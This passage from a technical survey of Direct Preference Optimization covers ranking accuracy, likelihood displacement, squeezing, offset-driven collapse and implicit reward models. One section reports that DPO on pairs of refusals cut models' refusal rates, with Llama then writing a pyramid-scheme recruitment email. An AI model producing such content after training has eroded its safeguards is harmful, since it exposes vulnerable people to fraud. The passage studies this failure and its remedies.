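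The opposing view is that ranking accuracy tests DPO on something it was not designed to do. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) define contextual preference accuracy, which is reward accuracy with half credit for ties. They show that minimising DPO's logistic loss also maximises this accuracy, and that the shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. For example, a loss within 0.01 of the lowest possible value puts accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best possible. No such guarantee holds for raw ranking. Wills and colleagues add that high contextual preference accuracy does not by itself mean better generated text.

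On this view, a policy can learn a preference correctly without reversing a difference in text frequency. As the previous section showed, perfect training with β = 0.1 makes B more likely than A only if at least 96% of people prefer B. If 84% do, a policy that reached a loss of 0.036 on this pair would be overconfident. A well-trained policy should therefore keep A more likely than B, even though this counts as ranking the pair wrongly.

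This defence depends on β. With β = 0.01, an 84% preference corresponds to a log-ratio gap of more than 160 nats, and the optimal policy would make B far more probable than A. The low accuracy of a model such as Zephyr must then be largely due to training that stops well short of the optimum. It is doubtful that training for longer would be better, because win rate fell in the Pythia run while ranking accuracy was still rising.

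Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy also ignore how often the policy would write either response. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two conditions for evaluating a model with preference data. The evaluation must give a higher score to a response that people prefer more often, and it must weight responses by how frequently the model produces them. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. They also worked on the 2024 study, and they note that both accuracies have correlated little with win rate in practice.

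This objection is strong for long responses, since the policy could give B's advice more often in different wording while B itself stayed less probable than A. Cho points out in *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …* that lowering the loss on a fixed set of pairs doesn't guarantee that their good responses will be likely compared with all other text. He proposes drawing new pairs from the current policy as often as the budget allows.

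### Evidence from newer models

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that models trained with DPO still rank many pairs wrongly by raw likelihood. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. After DPO, the model ranked 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly. A better reference would not remove the problem, because even a model already trained with SimPO, a reference-free method that targets this mismatch, ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly.

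Yuan and colleagues attribute this to what they call premature satisfaction. Suppose β is 1, the chosen response's log-probability starts 3 nats below the rejected one's, and training reduces the gap to 1 nat. The ranking is still wrong, but the pair's weight in the gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Without the reference model, the weight would be 0.731. Their DPO variant, HyPO, sets the reference model's gap to zero whenever that model assigns the rejected response a higher probability, and otherwise leaves the loss unchanged.

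| Method | Ranking accuracy | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| DPO with added training on chosen responses | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% |

Both measures improved here, which supports the view that the reference model can hold back useful learning. But ranking accuracy rose only slightly, and the model still misranked four in ten pairs. The comparison between DPO and HyPO used β = 0.01. At that value, a gain of 2 nats lowers a pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.495, so premature satisfaction could matter only for pairs with much larger gaps than in the worked example. Yuan and colleagues also warn that their change can amplify labelling errors, because it overrides the reference model even when that model is right and the label is wrong.

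Liu, Yu and colleagues drew a different lesson from the 2024 study. They reasoned that if DPO rarely corrects difficult pairs, training should focus less on them. Their method, FocalPO, gives less weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. On Llama-3-Instruct 8B, it achieved a length-controlled win rate of 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Giving the incorrectly ranked pairs extra weight produced worse results than DPO.

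FocalPO and HyPO act on different pairs, so they do not contradict each other. FocalPO uses the implicit reward to identify misranked pairs, while HyPO uses the reference model's raw ranking. Once B has gained 3 nats on A, the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly, but the raw ranking is still wrong. HyPO would give this pair more weight than DPO does, and FocalPO would not treat it as an error. FocalPO's success therefore does not settle whether training should try to reverse raw rankings.

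Some researchers still use ranking accuracy because it takes much less computation than win rate. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it as the main measure for studying training, but treats it as a predictor of later performance only when the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model is within a certain range.

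## What can drift without the loss registering it?

The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it stays the same if both log-ratios fall by the same amount. After the training described earlier, the stock reply A and the specific reply B about the dense loaf had log-probabilities of −13 and −43, and the loss with β = 0.1 was 0.554. Suppose that both replies then lose another 20 nats, which makes each of them about 500 million times less probable:

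| | After some training | After both lose 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of A | −1 | −21 |
| Log-ratio of B | +2 | −18 |
| Margin | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.554 | 0.554 |

The labeller preferred B, but B is now far less probable than it was before training. The loss, the margin and the reward accuracy do not show this.

Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, make the same point by multiplying both probabilities by a common factor M, which cancels from the loss just as the partition function does. The factor also cancels in IPO, because its target is also a difference between log-ratios. If the data compared every possible response to a prompt, M would have to equal one, since the probabilities must add up to one. But a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt, so many policies reach the same loss. Jiang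 and colleagues conclude that the KL regularisation in DPO and IPO therefore fails in practice.

### Probability that leaves the pair

Any probability that the pair loses must go to responses that nobody labelled. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, illustrate this with a reference model that gives three responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair says that B is better than A. The table adds two invented policies that both make B one and a half times as probable as A:

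| | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| B (chosen) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| C (not in the data) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| DPO loss with β = 1 | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Policy 1 has moved probability from A to B, in line with the label. Policy 2 has halved B's probability and gives C three quarters of the time, although the data contain no evidence about C. The KL penalty in RLHF would distinguish the two policies because it averages the log-ratio over the policy's own responses, including C, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for A and B.

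### Likelihood displacement

In practice, the probability of the chosen response often falls during DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss improves. This differs from low ranking accuracy, since a policy can correct a pair's ranking while both responses become less probable. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

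Earlier explanations involved limited model capacity, long responses or interactions between many training examples. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained the model on a single prompt with one-token answers in each run. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. Each run took 100 DPO steps with β = 0.1, and the researchers tested up to ten prompts per pair of answers.

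| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

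In the first row, probability moved from "Yes" to "yes" and to versions with a space in front, which hardly matters to a reader. In the other rows, training a model to prefer one answer also made an opposite answer more probable.

The figures are the largest falls between any two steps. The swing to an opposite answer could be temporary. In the OLMo-1B runs that preferred "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 nearly all the gains had gone to spellings of "no".

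### Why similar responses cause displacement

At each position, a model computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. The model multiplies the two together to get the token's logit, a score that it then converts into a probability. For a pair of one-token responses, a DPO update moves the hidden state in the direction

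(output vector of the chosen token) − (output vector of the rejected token).

Every other token whose output vector points in this direction gains too. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the difference may point towards an unrelated or opposite meaning.

An invented example with one number per token shows how. Let the number stand for agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the direction of the update is −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5, towards agreement. Suppose that several updates move the hidden state by +1 in total:

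| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | −1 | 0.66 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.10 | −1.5 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.05 | +1 | 0.29 |

"No" was 8.5 times as probable as "Never" and is now 14 times as probable, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost. Real output vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same product determines which tokens gain the most probability.

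For longer responses, the hidden states of the two texts matter as well. The researchers derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = (sum of the chosen response's hidden states) · (sum of the rejected response's hidden states) − ‖sum of the chosen response's hidden states‖²,

where the dot is the product of two vectors and ‖…‖ is a vector's length. A higher score means that the responses are more similar to the model, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

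Razin and colleagues tested this by sorting pairs from UltraFeedback by their scores and training models separately on five groups of 512 pairs. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the group with the lowest scores. Neither the number of edits between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden states predicted the result. The score also depends on length, and high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response, so the researchers used a length-normalised version to filter data.

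### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

Displacement did damage when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each training prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 such requests, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type. The models were already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

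After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama originally wrote two polite refusals, but after training on them it wrote the email.

No training label had favoured a harmful response over a refusal. Most pairs compared two refusals, like "No" and "Never", and probability moved from both to compliance. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of harmful answers, also lowered the refusal rate. The researchers used the largest learning rate at which the loss still fell, which may have reduced refusals more than a smaller rate would have.

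### The squeezing effect

Another mechanism depends on how models turn logits into probabilities. When an update lowers the probability of one token, it lowers that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most probable token gains the most, and the others can lose probability even though their logits have risen. Ren and Sutherland (2024) analyse this in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and call it the squeezing effect.

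The table gives an invented example in which the update acts on a rejected token that was already very improbable:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 80% | +0.80 | 88.7% |
| A good alternative | 15% | +0.15 | 8.7% |
| Another alternative | 4.9% | +0.05 | 2.6% |
| Rejected | 0.1% | −1.00 | 0.02% |

The rejected token had only 0.1% to lose, but the favourite gained almost nine percentage points, nearly all of it from the two alternatives.

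The example leaves out the half of a DPO update that makes the chosen response more probable. If the chosen and rejected tokens followed the same text, the two halves would cancel in the logit of every other token. In longer responses, the texts soon diverge, so the two halves act at different positions and don't fully cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the effect only for a single prediction, and note that it can become more complicated when training on whole responses. In their DPO experiments, every response they tracked became less probable, including rewordings of the chosen one. They suggest that the missing probability went to the continuations that were already most probable, which would also explain why models repeat phrases after too much DPO.

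Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already improbable. This is common when other models or people wrote the pairs, as with the Qwen responses used for Olmo 3. Responses sampled from the policy itself are more probable, and Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason training on them often works better. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) therefore proposes making the rejected responses more probable before running DPO. With this step, the other responses lost probability more slowly.

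*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that are obviously bad but still produce large updates. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions.

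### A few tokens account for most of the fall

DPO usually improves a model's writing despite displacement. Im and colleagues attribute this to how the fall in likelihood is distributed over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10. A single token can therefore lower a whole response's log-ratio while the other tokens change little.

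Counts for two other models suggest that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the fall. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.9% of tokens were outliers, with an average log-ratio of −4.1, compared with −0.3 over all tokens. These outliers accounted for about two thirds of the total fall. In OLMo-7B, 1.8% of tokens accounted for a similar share. Many of the outliers were pieces of words, punctuation marks, line breaks or common words such as "the".

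To limit displacement, Im and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

λ × (log [(p_chosen + p_rejected) / (q_chosen + q_rejected)])²,

where p is a response's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference model. Each is length-normalised, which means taking the |y|-th root for a response of |y| tokens. The weight λ was between 0.025 and 0.1 in most of their tests. The penalty is zero when the pair's total is unchanged and grows when it moves in either direction.

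In the three-response example, policy 1 keeps the pair's total probability at 0.70, so its penalty is zero. Policy 2 lowers the total to 0.25, so its penalty is λ × (log(0.25/0.70))² = 1.06 × λ. The penalty therefore distinguishes two policies that have the same DPO loss. It cannot prevent probability from shifting among unlabelled responses, since it depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in the pair.

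Adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO gives N-DPO, and adding it to the reference-free SimPO gives N-SimPO. Im and colleagues compared them with two older remedies. One adds a likelihood term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response, as in supervised fine-tuning. The other, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. All runs used UltraFeedback. The table gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 in percent, with the average change on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks in brackets:

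| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |
| SimPO | 26.3 (−3.3) | 26.7 (+1.1) | 5.2 (−0.7) |
| N-SimPO | 26.1 (−3.4) | 25.5 (+3.7) | 8.7 (−4.8) |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
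| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |

N-DPO beat DPO on both win rate and benchmark scores for all three models. N-SimPO did not consistently beat SimPO. It raised OLMo's win rate but lowered its benchmark scores, and did the opposite for Llama.

Part of N-DPO's gain comes from length normalisation rather than the penalty. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty to length-normalised DPO raised the win rate by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. Outlier tokens also explain the gain better for some models than others. On Llama, N-DPO made the extreme falls much smaller. On Mistral, the win rate improved even though the average outlier went from −4.1 to −6.0, but the best N-DPO run there also used a higher learning rate than the DPO run.

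### A shift shared by both responses

Displacement can be so severe that a model ranks responses almost perfectly but can no longer write coherent text. In the main experiment of *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four responses for a driving agent, ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. The loss scored each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. After 504 steps, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of unseen lists. But 96% of the texts it generated were degenerate, and almost all of those repeated "textt", a fragment to which the original model had assigned an extremely low probability.

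To find the cause, they compared the model's final hidden states before and after training. Much of the change was the same vector, which they call the common-mode offset, at every position, for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected responses. Adding this vector to the original model's hidden states lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 nats per token in four runs that collapsed. The margin between the two scores changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats on average.

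Adding one vector to every hidden state does not change all scores by exactly the same amount, because the effect depends on the token and its context. The offset can therefore affect the loss. Li and colleagues prove that a small offset affects the loss only through the vector's component along one particular direction. The offsets they measured were nearly perpendicular to that direction.

They tested in four ways whether the offset causes the collapse:

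- **Keeping only the offset.** Adding the offset alone to the original model's hidden states made the collapse token the most probable one at nearly every position of the rejected responses. The rest of the change in the hidden states rarely did so.
- **Hiding it from the loss.** When they subtracted the offset before computing the rejected responses' scores, training on the driving data no longer produced a collapse in Llama-2-7B.
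- **Adding it to a healthy model.** The original model then produced the collapse token on every held-out prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.
- **Removing it from a collapsed model.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits reduced degenerate outputs on 60 prompts from 100% to none. The model could continue text normally again, though it did not produce the answer format it was supposed to learn.

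These tests are strong evidence that the offset drives this kind of collapse. The mechanism also differs from squeezing, which favours tokens that are already probable. The collapse tokens typically started 17 to 39 nats below the original model's most probable token.

For the collapse token to become the most probable one, the offset has to close the gap between it and the original model's most probable token. Li and colleagues define the offset's dose as the boost it gives the collapse token divided by that gap. In the runs they followed step by step, the collapse token never became the most probable token at a majority of positions while the median dose was below one. A dose above one was not always enough to cause collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dose reached 2.75, but the model's text stayed nearly as fluent as before.

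Of 17 base-model lineages with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed within six times the standard amount of training. Twelve of these put most of the displaced probability on a single token, and the other two mostly cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Llama-3.2-3B was the clearest exception. The other exceptions, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, received at most three times the standard amount of training.

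### Why a reference model does not prevent collapse

The same researchers compared several losses on UltraFeedback pairs. For each loss, they calculated a per-token demand, the lead per token at which a pair's weight in the gradient drops to about 1% of its value at zero margin. Beyond this lead, the loss hardly separates the two responses further. The final column gives the percentage of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. Unless the table lists otherwise, the runs started from Llama-2-7B without supervised fine-tuning.

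| Loss | Amount of training | Demand (nats per token) | Dose | Degenerate outputs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
| Per-token ranking with a reference model | 3× | 42 | 4.53 | 99% | 17% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, all weights trained | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
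| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
| SimPO from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference. The reference model's contribution to each pair stays the same however far the policy raises or lowers the probabilities of both responses together.

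Li and colleagues attribute DPO's stability to how small a log-ratio difference it needs before a pair has little effect on training. A pair's weight in the gradient drops to about 1% when the margin reaches 5. With β = 0.1, this takes a difference of 50 nats summed over the whole response, or about 0.3 nats per token, since the responses averaged 182 tokens. The per-token loss averages over tokens instead of summing, so with its β of 0.12 the difference must average 5/0.12 ≈ 42 nats per token.

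This explanation has limits. DPO's demand depends on β and on response length, and at Zephyr's β of 0.01 it would be about 2.7 nats per token, close to SimPO's. The experiments also included β values as low as 0.0003, for which the same formula gives about 92 nats per token. Probability became more concentrated as β fell, but the dose never exceeded one in a DPO run. Summing over the response may therefore protect the model in some way that the demand does not measure.

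A model can also deteriorate without repeating itself. Training the base model with SimPO for the standard amount produced few repetitive texts, but the outputs were strings of unrelated words and won only 10% of comparisons. Adding SimPO's offset to the original model did not reproduce this damage, so something other than the offset must have caused it. Starting from a fine-tuned model helped at first, but tripling the training lowered the win rate from 63% to 34%.

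None of this showed up in ranking measures. Across 17 Llama-2 runs, those with higher accuracy on held-out pairs tended to have lower win rates (rank correlation −0.78). Part of this correlation probably comes from differences between the losses, since the DPO runs had both the lowest accuracy and the highest win rates.

### Comparing the remedies

The likelihood term's effect varies widely between tests. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, it stopped the refusal rate from falling and raised the log-probability of the chosen responses by 20 to 29 nats. On UltraFeedback, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rate from 18.8% to 4.1%. The model had written the chosen responses itself in the refusal experiment, whereas the UltraFeedback responses came from other models. Imitating other models' responses may have made a capable chat model worse.

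In the refusal experiment, filtering the data raised the refusal rate more than adding the likelihood term did. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which mostly removed comparisons between two refusals or between two harmful answers. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusals fell again when more were kept.

Li and colleagues tested the other remedies on the driving data with three times the standard amount of training. Their own method hides the offset from the loss, penalises either the offset's length or the largest boost it gives to any token, and includes a likelihood term.

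| Remedy (Llama-2-7B) | Share of displaced probability on one token | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | 71% | 2% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% |
| Offset control with a likelihood term | 20% | 6–12% |

Only offset control kept the displaced probability from gathering on one rare token. It also prevented collapse in three other base models, with little loss of ranking accuracy. The likelihood term alone, however, produced fewer degenerate texts. With that term, the collapse token still became dominant, but only after the end of the answer, where the term has no effect. A user would not notice this unless the model kept writing.

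On UltraFeedback, the practical difference was small. Models trained with offset control won 65% of comparisons with the starting model, those trained with the likelihood term alone won 64%, and those trained with ordinary DPO won 66% to 68%. Offset control therefore matters mainly for losses with a high demand, such as those that rank whole lists. For ordinary preference data, the evidence is stronger for N-DPO, although it did not prevent the collapse token from taking over on the driving data.

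### When displacement is harmless

Even perfect training makes some chosen responses less probable. In the question about Saturn's moons, a labeller might have to choose between "Europa" and "Io", which are both wrong. At the optimum, both lose probability to the correct answer, "Titan", so the chosen answer becomes less probable although the policy has improved. But this pair doesn't distinguish Titan from a third wrong answer, so DPO needs other training examples to learn to favour Titan.

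DPO can raise the likelihood of the chosen responses, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it inevitably lowers it, because their expected log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence, which is never negative. For responses sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it cannot be above zero, but chosen responses can have a higher log-ratio than this average. When Razin and colleagues used human-labelled refusals and harmful answers, the log-probability of the chosen refusals rose by 25 nats in one model and 55 in the other.

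The size of the fall in a chosen response's log-probability is a poor measure of harm. The chosen refusals still lost 46 nats in Gemma and 28 in Llama after filtering, compared with 59 and 48 without it. Yet the refusal rate rose with filtering, because the lost probability went to other refusals, and dropped sharply without it, because the probability went to harmful answers.

Developers therefore need to look at what the policy writes during training as well as the probabilities of the stored pairs. Hidden states may give an earlier sign of collapse. In seven of nine lineages, before the collapse token took over, it was already among the eight tokens that the offset boosted most, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Li and colleagues found this pattern in completed runs and have not yet used it to stop a run in progress.

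## How well does the log-ratio judge responses it was not trained on?

A policy and its reference model can score any response to any prompt, including one that another model wrote. Together they form an implicit reward model, which DPO produces at no extra cost. The usual alternative is an explicit reward model of the kind that RLHF uses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out how little separates the two. Both can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. Only the source of the score differs:

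- explicit reward = u · h(x,y), where h(x,y) is the network's hidden state after the whole response and u is a trained vector, the linear output layer;
- implicit reward = β × log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The comparisons below use reward accuracy on pairs outside the training data, where guessing gives 50%.

### Accuracy on new data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Each run used one of three preference datasets for training and five others for testing. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on new pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on the other datasets. The paper reports that the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average, and by at most 7%, across five kinds of distribution shift. The explicit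 model also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the model that wrote the responses.

Razin and colleagues used six instruction-tuned models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback until both kinds of reward model ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 then reworded the responses in 200 test pairs, or translated them into French or Spanish. Pairs from mathematics and code tested a change of domain. A second set of runs trained on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematical solutions. These are the average accuracies in percent:

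| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on mathematics | Implicit, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
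| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models handle changes of wording worse than explicit ones do, but handle changes of domain as well or better. The chat runs support the claim about wording only indirectly, because the explicit model already led by 10.6 points on the original test pairs. Its lead was 10.8 points after paraphrasing and only 3 to 5 points after translation. The researchers argue that ordinary test pairs resemble the training pairs in meaning and differ mainly in wording. The mathematics runs are clearer evidence. Both kinds of model scored 97% on new RewardMATH pairs, but on the mathematics pairs from RewardBench, which the researchers count as a change of wording, the explicit model scored 98.8% and the implicit one scored close to chance.

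The implicit model had an advantage on code with both training sets, and the researchers leave the cause to future work. This advantage limits how far the earlier result from Lin and colleagues generalises, because they concentrated on chat, instruction following and summarisation.

### Why particular tokens matter so much

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues calculate how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the data. They assume that training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden states fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is then proportional to

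h(new response) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)).

Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a new response gains reward if it means much the same as the chosen one, even if the two share no tokens.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term is the similarity of the hidden states at the two positions, multiplied by this coefficient:

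(1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − P(new token in the training token's place) − P(training token in the new token's place) + the overlap between the two next-token distributions.

The sum adds terms from the chosen response and subtracts terms from the rejected one. A pair of identical tokens always has a positive coefficient, but a pair of different tokens can have a negative one, particularly if each was likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Making a chosen response more probable can therefore lower the reward of another response that says the same thing.

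In an invented example with one-word answers, the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected one is "no", while "certainly" and "nope" do not occur in the data. One small update raises the logit of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. For the explicit model, suppose the hidden states encode only how strongly an answer agrees.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in log-ratio | Change in explicit reward |
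|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.50 | +0.1 | +0.067 | +0.10 |
| no (rejected) | 0.20 | −0.1 | −0.133 | −0.10 |
| certainly | 0.20 | 0 | −0.033 | +0.09 |
| nope | 0.10 | 0 | −0.033 | −0.09 |

When training raises the probability of "yes" by more than it lowers that of "no", other tokens must lose probability, because probabilities add up to one. "Certainly" and "Nope" lose the same amount of implicit reward, so they stay tied however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden states, the implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50%, while the explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

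Real training also changes the hidden states, and real responses are longer. The researchers therefore trained four small models, with no weights frozen, to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement. The chosen responses were sentences such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones were like "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly on new statements. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones preferred the disagreeing response almost every time and scored 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. However, the test contained only two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases, so a few consistent reversals were enough to produce this figure. The gap of about 11 points on paraphrased UltraFeedback responses is a better guide to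 the usual size of the problem.

The reference model does not appear to cause the gap in generalisation between implicit and explicit reward models. Razin and colleagues also trained implicit reward models without a reference model, and explicit reward models that read the hidden state at every token instead of only the last. Neither change accounted for the gap. They also tested a reward model whose score is the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when prompted to judge whether a response is correct. It generalised like the explicit reward models. This fits their analysis, because the scored token is the same for every response and only the hidden state before it varies.

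### Verifying answers without producing them

An older explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has a harder task. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The 2025 workshop paper *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* takes this view.

Razin and colleagues prove that recognising correct answers does not require learning to write them. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit reward can meet this standard even if, for every prompt,

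P(correct answer under π) ≤ P(correct answer under π_ref) × exp(δ/β).

A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never produces a correct answer. If the reward is δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, the optimal policy's implicit reward is exactly δ higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one. As shown earlier, rewards that span a range of δ cannot raise any probability by more than a factor of exp(δ/β), which is about 20 when δ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the optimal policy therefore solves it at most about once in 50 million, yet still ranks every pair of correct and incorrect answers correctly.

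This is possible because the log-ratio measures how much a log-probability has changed, not how high it is. A correct answer can have a higher log-ratio than a wrong one while remaining far less probable, as with the specific reply about the dense loaf.

The theorem shows that such a verifier exists, but not that training will find it. The factor can also be enormous, such as exp(100) when δ = 1 and β = 0.01. The theorem depends on the factor staying the same as problems grow. If the reference model's chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with prompt length, a fixed factor cannot offset that decline.

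The researchers tested the idea on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route only requires looking up its edges, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 graphs with ten vertices, each with one correct and one incorrect route, and used another 200 graphs for testing:

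| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on test graphs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit model was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, but its policy produced no correct cycles when sampled once for each of the 1,200 graphs. A low success rate was to be expected. Ten vertices have about 3.6 million orderings, and one cycle accounts for only 20 of them, so if a graph has a single cycle, a random ordering is correct about once in 181,000 attempts. A policy 20 times better than random would still succeed only about once in 9,000 attempts.

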